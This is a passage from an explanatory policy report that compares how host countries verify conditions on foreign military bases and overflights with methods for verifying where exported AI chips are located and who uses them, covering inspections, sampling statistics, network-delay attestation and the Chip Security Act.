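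In July, the United States again asked to use British bases. President Trump had threatened Iran's civilian infrastructure, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK’s Burnham faces test as Trump seeks British bases for Iran attack* (2026). The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, approved the request and kept Starmer's description of the strikes as defensive, according to a Bloomberg report in The Jerusalem Post, *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*. The House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) records that fighting had since resumed. Healey's exclusion of power plants had become the condition most likely to matter.

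### Spain's refusal

Spain hosts American forces at Rota and Morón, which the two countries operate jointly under Spanish sovereignty. The United States needs the Spanish government's express authorization to use the bases for offensive operations, according to Segre's *El govern espanyol nega a Estats Units el permís*. Spain withheld that authorization in March 2026. Foreign Minister José Manuel Albares said that the bases would not be used for anything outside the agreement with Washington or contrary to the UN Charter, as Geo News' *US jets leave Spanish bases after Madrid refuses their use* (2026) reports.

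Spain's term was easier to check than Britain's, which permitted some parts of the bombing campaign and forbade others. An American aircraft that used Rota or Morón for the attack on Iran would break Spain's term whatever it bombed. The public could also follow some of the flights. Fifteen American aircraft left the two bases after the strikes began, according to The Insider's *Испания запретила США использовать свои базы для ударов по Ирану*, a Russian-language report based on Reuters and the flight-tracking site FlightRadar24. Nine refueling planes flew from Morón toward Germany, and two aircraft flew from Rota toward southern France. The site did not show the routes of the other four.

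These flights suggest that the Americans took the refusal seriously, but they do not show whether the refueling planes had helped the attackers before leaving. Defense Minister Margarita Robles flatly denied that they had, and her ministry was better placed to know than anyone following the flights online. After the move, the planes could still refuel the same bombers from Germany. As far as outsiders can tell, Spain kept its territory out of the operation. At the end of March it also closed its airspace to American flights taking part in the war, according to El Día's *España cierra su espacio aéreo a aviones de EE.UU* (2026).

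Spain's refusal depends on who governs the country. *Would Spain Again Say No to the Next Major Attack on Iran?* (Mamedov, 2026) recounts an election debate on November 19 in which Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez asked his conservative rival, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, whether he regretted backing the war. If a government authorized use of the bases for the next attack, that use would no longer breach the agreement, even if its terms stayed the same.

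### What brings a breach to light

| Case | What observers could see | What they could not see | What revealed the facts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Ships in port | Weapons on board | American archives and retired officials | About 50 years to official admission |
| Diego Garcia | Little, on a remote island | Prisoners on board | American admission | About 6 years |
| New Zealand | The type of ship | Weapons on board | Nothing; the decision did not require them | None |
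| Britain, 2026 | Some bomber takeoffs | Targets | Nothing so far | Unknown |
| Spain, 2026 | Aircraft leaving | Any earlier support for the attack | Flight trackers, in part | A few days |

Observation can reveal a breach only if the condition concerns something visible. Flight trackers were useful in Spain because the question was whether American aircraft were using the bases at all. Even then, the evidence depended on the Americans broadcasting their aircraft's positions, and they can fly without doing so, as they did from Fairford.

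Independent information was usually incomplete, but it prompted questions that governments would otherwise have avoided. In 2008, Britain compiled a list of flights for Washington based on suspicions about particular flights, though only American records could show who had been on board. In Japan, outsiders with copies of the documents eventually made it untenable for the government to deny the secret pacts. This took decades because the documents that could prove the pacts were secret in both Japan and the United States, and the Japanese government did not want to publish its own.

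Admissions by the user are the least dependable source of information about breaches. A government can correct an honest mistake with little harm to itself, as the CIA did over Diego Garcia, but it has good reason to hide a deliberate breach. Hosts therefore probably learn of a larger share of clerical errors than of deliberate violations, and a host that has received no admissions cannot conclude much from that.

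## Conditions on overflight and refueling stops

A foreign force with no base in a country may still want to cross its airspace or land there for fuel. The host may have only an hour to observe an aircraft on the ground and has no close contact during an overflight, so it does most of its checking on paper before the aircraft arrives.

### State aircraft and civil aircraft

The 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, known as the Chicago Convention, gives every state full sovereignty over the airspace above its land and territorial waters. Article 3 treats aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft (United Nations, 1948). Under Article 3(c), a state aircraft may not fly over or land in another country without that country's authorization, and it must follow the authorization's terms. An air force that lands with permission but ignores a condition therefore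 breaches both the treaty and its promise to the host.

Civil aircraft have much freer access than state aircraft. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the International Legal Obligations of Council of Europe Member States* (2006), by legal experts who advise Europe's main human rights organization, explains that a civil aircraft on an unscheduled flight can cross a country or stop there to refuel without prior permission. The host can order it to land and can search it on arrival or departure. State aircraft need permission, but under customary law the host cannot search them unless the captain consents. A government with something to hide can therefore gain from either status.

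An aircraft's status depends on what it is doing at the time, so the same plane can be a civil aircraft on one flight and a state aircraft on the next. In 1985 American forces made an Egyptian airliner land in Italy. The Egyptian government had chartered it to carry suspected terrorists out of Egypt. The United States argued that the airliner was a state aircraft because of its official purpose, the armed soldiers on board and the secrecy of the mission. By that reasoning, the chartered jets that the CIA later used to move its prisoners were also state aircraft and needed permission from every country they crossed.

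Instructions from air traffic control do not count as permission unless the two states have accepted that practice. Controllers clear flights to keep aircraft apart and have no authority to decide whether a foreign air force should be there.

### A clearance request, entry by entry

Some states give each other standing permission, for example for a year at a time. Otherwise the applicant sends a note through diplomatic channels, usually to the host's foreign ministry. For example, an air force might ask to refuel a C-130 transport plane at Shannon Airport in Ireland on its way from Maine to Germany, declaring 20 passengers and a cargo of spare parts. The table uses the entries that the Venice Commission lists as usual, plus cargo.

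| Entry | What controllers or airport staff can confirm | What rests on the applicant's word |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, aircraft type, registration | The call sign on radar; the type and tail number, once someone sees the plane | What equipment is inside |
| Route and times | The track within the host's airspace | The track beyond it, unless other countries share their data |
| Origin | The last airport, by asking the controllers there | Where the cargo and passengers started |
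| Destination | The next airport, once the plane lands there | Where the cargo and passengers go afterwards |
| Cargo | Nothing, unless someone opens it | The contents |
| Passengers | The number who get off at Shannon | Their names, and whether they are traveling willingly |
| Purpose | Nothing directly | The whole entry |

The entries that controllers can confirm sometimes cast doubt on the others. If a flight declared as transport is made by a surveillance plane, or circles for two hours off the coast, the declared purpose is probably false. But a C-130 full of ammunition looks the same on radar as one full of spare parts, and it takes the same route. If the plane crosses Ireland without landing, Irish airport staff never see it either.

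### Ireland's conditions at Shannon

Ireland belongs to no military alliance, but American forces have used Shannon as a refueling stop for decades. The Irish Statute Book's *Air Navigation (Foreign Military Aircraft) Order, 1952* (1952) bars foreign military aircraft from flying over or landing in the country without the foreign minister's express invitation or permission, and aircraft that are admitted must follow any stipulations the minister makes. Only search and rescue flights can enter without permission. AirNav Ireland's *GEN 1.6 Summary of national regulations and international agreements/conventions* (2026), the current list of regulations for pilots, still includes the order.

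The order does not mention weapons. The Department of Foreign Affairs sets the conditions and lists them on its *Foreign Military Aircraft Overflights and Landings* page. An applicant must confirm that the aircraft is unarmed, carries no arms, ammunition or explosives, and will not gather intelligence, and that the flight is not part of a military exercise or operation. A mechanic on the tarmac could see missiles under a fighter's wings, but someone would have to open the crates to find ammunition. Whether a flight is part of an operation depends on orders that only the visitor has.

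Ireland has long accepted the applicant's confirmation. In 1993 a member of parliament asked what inspections the ministry had carried out on foreign military aircraft. According to the written reply, in the Oireachtas' *Foreign Military Aircraft* (1993), Ireland gave permission on condition that the governments concerned accepted its terms.

Most American overflights involve no request. Under a 1959 arrangement, US military aircraft can cross Ireland without notice if they are unarmed, carry only cargo and passengers, and follow the navigation rules. The US Embassy reports the flights afterwards, once a month. The US government therefore decides whether each flight qualifies. Under the ministry's summary, crated ammunition on an unarmed plane might count as "cargo", although the standard conditions forbid carrying it.

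Journalists have shown that outsiders can check official overflight counts. In January 2026 reporters used open-source software to track 34 American military aircraft through Irish airspace, while the official figure was two, according to The Irish Times' *248 US military flights over Ireland went unreported due to ‘administrative error’* (2026). The ministry then added 248 flights to eight months of statistics and blamed an administrative error. The uncorrected statistics did not show a 56% rise in overflights in March, when the United States was bombing Iran.

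The aircraft tracked over Ireland in January included P-8 patrol planes pursuing a ship that American forces later boarded, which looks like a military operation. Washington either stretched the 1959 arrangement by treating those flights as ordinary transit, or asked for permission and got it, since Ireland refused no American request to land or overfly in the 15 months covered by the data.

Troops on chartered airliners come under a different rule, a 1973 order that bans munitions on civil aircraft, including troop charters, unless the transport minister grants an exemption, according to a minister's reply in the Oireachtas (2021). Ireland could search these planes because it classes them as civil. The Irish Times' *US troop numbers passing through Shannon soar 80%* (2026) reports that 3,604 American soldiers passed through Shannon in March, up from 2,012 in January. They typically carry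 personal weapons, for which the US government needs permission, but the Irish authorities rarely refuse permission and do not inspect American aircraft to enforce the rule.

Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, insisted in March that the United States was not using Shannon Airport for its war on Iran. The Irish Times' *Shannon Airport not being used to assist US war in Iran* (2026) reports that he also conceded that Ireland's capacity to investigate or intervene was "challenging and problematic". He may well have been right, but he relied mainly on the absence of evidence to the contrary.

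### The 2007 dispute over inspections

The Irish government had already defended its reliance on assurances in a dispute over CIA flights. The CIA's jets were registered as civil aircraft, so they could refuel at Shannon without diplomatic clearance. Under aviation practice, such a flight has to give only its call sign, last stop and next stop, and can do so at very short notice.

The Irish Human Rights Commission's *‘Extraordinary Rendition’*, published in 2007, called on the state to inspect suspect aircraft. Amnesty International had counted 79 landings in Ireland by four planes that had each taken part in at least one known rendition of a prisoner. The transport minister confirmed 48 landings by three of the planes. One of the three had changed its registration during the period, so even a plane's registration can mislead. Another plane had stopped at Shannon some days before it took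 Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA had seized by mistake, to Afghanistan. Nobody had evidence of a prisoner on board in Ireland.

The government agreed that it could search the planes without American consent. It declined to do so, mainly for these reasons:

- It had assurances from President George W. Bush and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice that the United States had not moved prisoners through Ireland. Few other European states had obtained as much.
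- These were statements of fact. Courts had been skeptical of a different kind of assurance, in which a state promises not to torture a prisoner after a transfer.
- Even the critics claimed only that the planes had passed through empty, so a search would have found nothing.
- Anyone planning a rendition could change call signs or lease another plane.

The second point has some merit. The White House could find out whether a CIA plane had carried a prisoner through Shannon, whereas nobody can be sure how a foreign prison will treat someone next year. But a factual assurance is only as reliable as the search behind it. In February 2008, about two months after the commission presented its review, Britain learned that the American assurances about Diego Garcia had been wrong.

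A president's assurances also depend on the staff who arrange flights. In June 2006 a civilian airliner landed at Shannon carrying a convicted US marine to serve his sentence. Irish law required the justice minister's consent, which nobody had requested. American officials explained that a local military office had put him on the earliest convenient flight without knowing the rule. The incident had nothing to do with rendition and was probably an honest mistake, but it happened while Ireland was relying on the president's assurances.

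In response to the point about empty planes, the commission argued that a country can help an unlawful transfer by refueling the plane on its way to collect the prisoner. An inspector might also find restraints, or fittings for them. To counter evasion, the commission proposed that officials keep adding to their list of suspect aircraft as new patterns appeared.

The government had also asked citizens with evidence to take it to the police. The commission told a committee of the Oireachtas (2007) that ordinary people could not get such evidence because they had no right to enter the relevant parts of the airport.

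It wanted operators to declare the purpose of each flight and the names of everyone on board before landing, with spot checks to test those declarations. If inspectors had picked one landing in 20 at random, they would have had about a 91% chance of searching at least one of the 48 confirmed landings (1 − 0.95<sup>48</sup>). That might have deterred the CIA from bringing prisoners through Shannon, but it would have had less effect on empty planes, which could have passed most inspections.

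The commission knew of no Irish searches of the planes, but at a UN hearing an Irish official recalled three inspections of civilian aircraft suspected of being used for renditions, according to Zarocostas in *US assured State that CIA flights never used Shannon*.

### Austria's interceptions

Austria is also neutral, and it lies between Germany and Italy, which both host large US bases. Unlike Ireland, it has combat jets that can visually inspect an aircraft in flight.

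On October 18, 2002, while the United States was building up forces for a possible attack on Iraq, the US Air Force filed a flight plan to take a KC-10 tanker across Austria. The War Zone's *The Time When The USAF Got Caught Trying To Sneak F-117s* reports that two F-117 stealth attack aircraft flew close under the tanker's wings. Austrian fighters identified them, and Austria made a formal diplomatic complaint, according to Defense News' *Austrian jets intercept US military planes two days in a row* (2026).

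The flight plan may have described the tanker accurately. The breach was that three aircraft flew under a plan that covered only one. A pilot alongside could see the extra aircraft at once, but could not have told whether the F-117s were armed, because they carry their bombs inside the fuselage.

Austria had caught undeclared American aircraft before. In October 1993 its controllers saw two F-16s maneuvering over Italy with no overflight announced, and sent two fighters to wait at the border. The F-16s held back until the Austrian pilots ran low on fuel, then sped across the Tyrol, where Austria is only about 45 to 50 kilometers wide. According to the air-combat history site ACIG, the controller had another pair of fighters ready.

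An interception can identify an aircraft before officials can determine whether it has permission to enter. In May 2026, Austria sent jets to intercept American special operations planes on two consecutive days. The planes turned back to Munich on the first day. On the second, the defense ministry could not immediately say whether the two aircraft had the necessary clearance, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Aircraft Accused Of Austrian Airspace Incursion*. US European Command said it had complied fully with Austrian law. Part of the uncertainty came from the host country's own records, as with Ireland's missing 248 flights.

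During the Iran war, European states set different limits on overflights. Austria refused American requests to use its airspace for the war, but did so case by case rather than under a general ban, according to TRT World's *Austria refuses US use of airspace for Iran-related military operations*. Daily Sabah's *Austria blocks US military overflights to Mideast, citing neutrality* reports that Switzerland turned away two reconnaissance planes but approved transport and maintenance flights connected with the war.

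The Swiss can check their distinction fairly easily, because a reconnaissance plane is a recognizable type. But it limits the war less than Austria's refusals do, since a transport plane can deliver bombs. Austria's refusals also cover those deliveries, but only if officials know that a flight is going to the war. An American plane that asks to fly from Germany to Italy may be on a routine trip or on the first leg of a journey to the Gulf.

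### When a host suspects a false declaration

The Venice Commission wrote its opinion after reports that the CIA had moved prisoners through Europe. A host country's options depend largely on how the operator declared the aircraft.

| How the aircraft presented itself | What the host may do | Search |
|---|---|---|
| As civil, and it is civil | Require it to land, if there are reasonable grounds to suspect misuse | Yes |
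| As civil, but it is on a state mission | Require it to land, and protest | Yes, because it has lost its claim to immunity |
| As a state aircraft, with permission but a concealed mission | Protest, refuse later flights or attach new conditions to them | Only if the captain consents |
| As a state aircraft, without permission | Intercept it, order it to leave or make it land | Probably, since immunity depends on the permission |

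A host country can search a plane presented as civil without first finding out whether it is. The Chicago Convention allows searches of civil planes, and a state that presents its own plane as civil cannot invoke an immunity it chose not to declare. Ireland could have used this argument at Shannon.

The third case is much harder for the host. A flight declared as military keeps its immunity even if the air force lies about what is inside. If Irish officials suspected that a C-130 with permission to land was carrying ammunition, they could question the crew and ask Washington for an explanation, but they could not open the hold without the captain's consent.

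The host's main leverage is over future flights, since it can refuse permission or grant it only if the visitor agrees to a search. The commission also wanted governments requesting permission to identify everyone on board and state whether each person was traveling voluntarily. But the Council of Europe's secretary general surveyed its member states and found no sign that they had made permission conditional on a waiver of immunity. Most did not seem to check effectively what state aircraft in transit were doing. One likely reason is that a government that demands searches will face the same demand when its own air force travels.

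The commission also concluded that European states must act when they have serious reasons to believe that a plane is taking prisoners to a place where they face torture. If it is a state plane posing as civil, the states must search it. This duty comes from human rights law, so it would not necessarily apply to a plane suspected of carrying undeclared weapons, which states may be allowed but not required to search. The opinion is advisory, and a government that does not want to confront an ally can say that its suspicions are not yet serious.

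An order to land may not work either. States must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight, so a determined pilot can ignore the order. Ireland also has no combat jets to send up, so it could only protest after the plane had left.

### The next airport

Suppose the C-130 from Maine leaves Shannon for Ramstein, an American air base in Germany. Irish controllers can follow it to the edge of their airspace, and German controllers can confirm that it landed. If soldiers at Ramstein then move the crates to another plane bound for the Gulf, everything in the Irish paperwork, including the destination, is still correct, even though the cargo is going to the war that Ireland did not want to assist.

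When the jet that would later collect El-Masri stopped at Shannon, Irish officials could have been correctly told its next stop and still not have known whom it would carry some days later. Similarly, knowing a data center's location is not enough to know where the results of its computing take effect.

A host can ask for the final destination as well as the next stop. The Venice Commission recommended that requests give this for each passenger, and a host could ask the same about cargo. The host could compare the answer with later evidence, as with an end-use statement. But the answer would still come from the applicant, and a truthful answer could be wrong a week later if commanders changed their plans. To follow the crates beyond Ramstein, Ireland would need help from Germany, and then from every country where the crates changed planes.

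## Checking where the chips are

An AI chip normally stays in one data center for years, so checking its location means confirming that it is still at the site listed in the license or the seller's records. Avellar and Grunewald assess several methods that governments or companies could have working within about a year.

BIS could do much of this checking itself, but it has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald expect that even this would not be enough. They favor methods that exporters or independent auditors can carry out. BIS would have to accredit the auditors, and no system for doing so exists yet.

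### Tracing shipping documents

An auditor takes a random sample of chips and follows each one through the records of its sale and delivery. The auditor first checks whether the names, quantities and destinations agree across the export license, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement. The auditor then compares these papers with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading (the document that accompanies air or sea freight), and the warehouse's record of what arrived. The exporter's compliance staff or BIS could do this work. BIS already has the authority, but it is unclear how systematically it uses it.

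Suppose a license covers 500 servers for a company in Kuala Lumpur, but the warehouse there signed for only 420. An auditor can learn from the records alone that 80 servers need explaining. If the warehouse signed for all 500, the records show that the servers arrived, but not whether they were still there a month later.

A recent case in Shanghai followed the second pattern. Bloomberg found servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in a data center there, and Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Investigators can start with that first buyer, who is identified in Gigabyte's records. Malaysia's trade minister has since urged NVIDIA to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, which would let his officials compare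 the seller's records with their own import data.

Tracing chips through documents mainly takes staff time, and Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading. But they consider it impractical to trace every chip through small resellers in many countries. They would use the method mostly to confirm that American exporters and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers. They rate its effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents and hide behind complicated company structures.

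### Visiting the data center

BIS staff or accredited auditors can inspect chips on site. Before the visit, the operator sends them its license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the names of the employees who will guide them. The inspectors then read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, compare them with the list, and take photographs that record the time and place. NVIDIA also checks some customers' sites after delivery.

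Prosecutors allege in the 2026 Super Micro indictment that one defendant in the replica-server scheme also posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the credentials of everyone they meet against the names they received in advance. A chip that is switched on can provide stronger evidence, because it can prove its identity with a cryptographic key stored in its hardware. Such a key is harder to copy than a label.

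This kind of inspection is good evidence that particular chips were in a particular building on a particular day, and Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective. But inspectors also need to know which chips *should* be there. BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require data centers to keep inventory logs. BIS did require logs and twice-yearly reports from data centers in its validated end-user program, but it removed that authorization in November. An inspector without a list can still notice that a building is far too small for the number of chips its owner bought.

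Inspections take a lot of labor and travel, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspections need no new technology, so they could start immediately where the host state consents.

Visits to declared sites reveal little about undeclared ones. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated its inspections in Iraq on individual facilities and failed to detect the country's secret nuclear weapons program. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of searching for hidden data centers, since only a few companies make the chips.

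### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to look at every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips on a list is missing and an inspector checks *n* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is present, and multiplying these together gives the probability that every check does. If 5% of the chips are missing, 59 checks will all come up clean with a probability of 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 4.8%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. Smaller losses take many more checks:

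| Share of chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of chips to check hardly depends on the size of the data center, as long as the data center holds many more chips than the sample. At five minutes a chip, 59 checks would take one inspector about five hours, whether the site holds 5,000 chips or 50,000.

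The larger an owner's fleet, the more chips can go missing before a sample of a given size is likely to reveal the loss. If 758 H100s, the number at which the licensing requirement for rented compute begins, go missing from a fleet of 10,000, an inspector needs to check 39 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. In a fleet of 100,000, the inspector needs to check 394.

The calculation holds only if the inspector chooses the chips at random. An operator who picks them, or who knows the choice well in advance, can make sure they are present. The list also has to be complete, because an inspector cannot draw a chip that nobody recorded. And the inspector has to recognize when a sampled chip is missing. If 5% of the chips are missing and convincing replicas replace half of those, the chance that 59 checks find a missing chip falls from 95% to about 78%.

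Errors in the list can also make an honest operator look guilty. A study of 1,056 NVIDIA A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If the only errors in an operator's list are a year of unrecorded replacements, 59 checks have about a 23% chance of finding at least one mismatch. An inspector who finds one missing chip should ask for the repair records before suspecting a crime.

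Fifty-nine clean checks do not show that every chip is there. If 2% were missing, all 59 checks would still find their chips about 30% of the time.

### Inspecting by video

BIS or an auditor can make some of the same checks over live video. The data center can install fixed cameras that the auditor connects to on a set day, or an employee can carry a camera through the building and follow the auditor's instructions. The auditor might ask the employee to show the outside of the building, then a particular rack, then the serial numbers of ten chips.

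Weapons inspectors have used fixed cameras for decades. The IAEA puts them in containers that reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands. Avellar and Grunewald would add a cryptographic certificate to each camera, so the auditor can tell which one took the pictures, and place every camera in view of another.

The auditor has to trust that the video is live and real, which is harder now that software can generate convincing footage. Unpredictable requests help. For example, the auditor can read out a code for the employee to write down and hold up to the camera, or change the route halfway through. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video inspection as moderately effective, below a visit in person.

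Video saves the cost of travel, though fixed cameras require some installation. Suitable cameras may also be hard to find, since the IAEA's are not sold commercially, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the best alternative they found records its location and the time in its footage. Having an employee film the site avoids the installation, so it suits a site that needs checking once, perhaps because its shipping papers did not match.

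### Asking for chips back

BIS could also ask owners to send in chips for inspection. It would draw serial numbers at random from a central register and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chosen chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would confirm that the chips were genuine and return them. BIS would investigate any owner whose chips arrived late or not at all.

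Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, though nobody has yet used it for export controls. Inspecting a chip in person at an embassy gives better evidence than a photograph, and the short deadline makes it unlikely that the chip came from far away. The method does not show which building the chip was in, and it gives weaker evidence when the chip might have been just across a border.

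The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a swapped serial number, and BIS would first have to create the register. To limit the expense, Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. BIS could lend owners replacement chips in the meantime.

They expect little disruption for owners, because data centers already swap out faulty chips and returns would add only a small fraction to that work. This is doubtful for a single site. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a data center with 10,000 chips replaces about 45, so 59 returns would more than double the work. BIS could avoid this by drawing the 59 from all the registered chips in a country. Each owner would then return few chips or none, but BIS would learn only about losses in the country as a whole and could easily miss one dishonest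 owner.

The replacement figures also come from A100 and H100 chips. Owners may find it harder to remove one chip from the newer systems that link 72 of them in a rack.

### Measuring network delay

A chip can also give evidence of its own location, because a signal takes time to travel. The measurement relies on *attestation*, in which a chip makes a cryptographically signed statement about its identity or condition. It works like this:

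1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because nobody knows the number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key that the manufacturer recorded for that chip. This confirms which chip replied.
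4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal spent at most 5 ms going each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and signing the reply take time. Even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the fastest possible speed, the chip would be within 1,500 km.

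If the landmark is in Singapore and gets a reply in 10 ms, the chip is not in Hainan or mainland China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away. The chip could still be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. If a second landmark in Jakarta gets a reply in 4 ms, the chip is within 400 km of Jakarta, which excludes the other two cities.

A slow reply is much less informative. A chip that takes 40 ms to answer the Singapore landmark might be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, or in Singapore on a congested network. The method is therefore better at disproving a claim than at finding a chip, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also notes. For example, a chip that answers Singapore in 10 ms cannot be in Paris, even if its owner says it is.

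Precision is limited even with good landmarks. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Parts of the Malaysian state of Johor are closer than that to Singapore, so the timing might not show which country a chip was in.

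Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware, the low-level software on the chip, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Spread over 100,000 chips, the yearly cost would be $25 to $125 each, which is tiny compared with the price of the chips. They also report that a rudimentary prototype worked on NVIDIA's H100.

The chip can reply only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so the method cannot track chips through ports and warehouses. A chip that never replies may still be in its box, broken or in China. BIS would need a register of chips to notice that one had not replied, and an inspector to find out why.

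Capable adversaries may also be able to interfere with the timing or gain control of a landmark. Scher and Thiergart consider the chip's private key the main weak point because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They had governments in mind as the likely cheats, and a smuggling ring would probably find extracting the key much harder. Some researchers want to do without the key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* identifies a chip by small differences in its timing, and *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) takes a similar approach.

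### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, introduced in 2025, can already report a chip's location, though it is mainly a tool for managing large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends NVIDIA data on temperature, power use and faults. Once a day or on request, the service also checks that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. The service is free, and NVIDIA has published the program's source code so customers can see what it collects.

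The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that the service uses network delay and can indicate which country a chip is in. NVIDIA's technical description does not explain how the service determines location.

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a service that lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. NVIDIA said the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nobody outside the company has checked that figure, and 100,000 is less than three times the 35,000 advanced chips that the US government approved for G42 alone.

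The announcement left out details that will determine how useful the requirement is. NVIDIA gave no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties. The requirement also covers only neoclouds, so it would apparently not apply to a trading company that bought servers and claimed they were for its own offices.

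Another gap is that the service's signed identity checks work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older H100s and H200s it also monitors. Without a signature, BIS would have to rely more on the customer's word about which H100 had replied. The prototype suggests this is not a permanent hardware limit.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

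The committee's text would let the department choose periodic on-site audits or inventories instead of measuring delays. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so operators could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because a sample loses most of its value if the operator can anticipate it. The department could fix this by requiring unannounced visits.

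The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm his account. NVIDIA's decision to require tracking of its own customers made the claim that it is infeasible harder to defend.

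In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on December 3, and that the act had changed little. The final text was not yet public, and neither the defense bill nor the Chip Security Act was law.

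Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip remotely. A chip that has never left its rack in Johor gives the same signed reply, after the same delay, whether a Malaysian bank or a developer in Shanghai is using it. Inspectors who counted every server in the building would not learn who was logged in either. Congress is handling remote use separately, in the AI Overwatch Act, which the leaders agreed to attach to the same defense bill.

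## Checking who is using the capacity

To find out who is using its chips, a compute provider has to confirm that each customer is a real company and then trace its ownership to the ultimate parent. The provider does this work, but its chip supplier will ask for the results.

### Documents, registers and lists

Chip sellers often do little to check their customers. Avellar and Grunewald report that the checks mostly consist of collecting a business name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, and that only some sellers compare the answers with a local business register. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that sellers also collect the registration number, the names of directors and top executives, the sites where the chips will run, the intended use and a signed statement ruling out military and weapons uses. Sellers would also record every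 parent company and *beneficial owner*, meaning a person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, with the percentage each one holds.

The customer supplies nearly all of this information, so a provider needs a second source for each answer. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) advises the same for letters of assurance. A company register can confirm the customer's name, registration number and directors, and in some countries its shareholders. Published accounts can show whether the business is large enough to need that much computing.

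The provider also compares every name in the file with the US government's lists, including the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists, the Denied Persons List of people who have lost their export privileges, the Unverified List and the Military End-User List. Software does this quickly, but a clean result means little, because a company founded last month is not on any list, and neither are most companies from restricted countries. WITA's *The Hidden Export Compliance Crisis Inside the Tariff Optimization Rush* warns exporters that screening against the government's consolidated list is no longer enough on its own.

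Suppose a startup with $300,000 in the bank asks to rent 500 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $720,000 a month, so someone else must be paying. The provider can ask who, and the startup might produce a contract with a large client or a letter from an investor. To resolve the red flag, the provider should confirm the answer directly with the client or investor and also check who owns that company.

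These checks also go out of date, because the lists grow and owners change. BIS added more than 340 parties from China, Russia and Iran to the Entity List in 2024, according to WITA. A provider can rerun the list checks automatically every night, but it will learn of a new shareholder only if the customer reports it or someone looks at the register again. The provider can require customers by contract to report new owners, and it can repeat the whole trace before each renewal.

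### A trace through a reseller and a holding company

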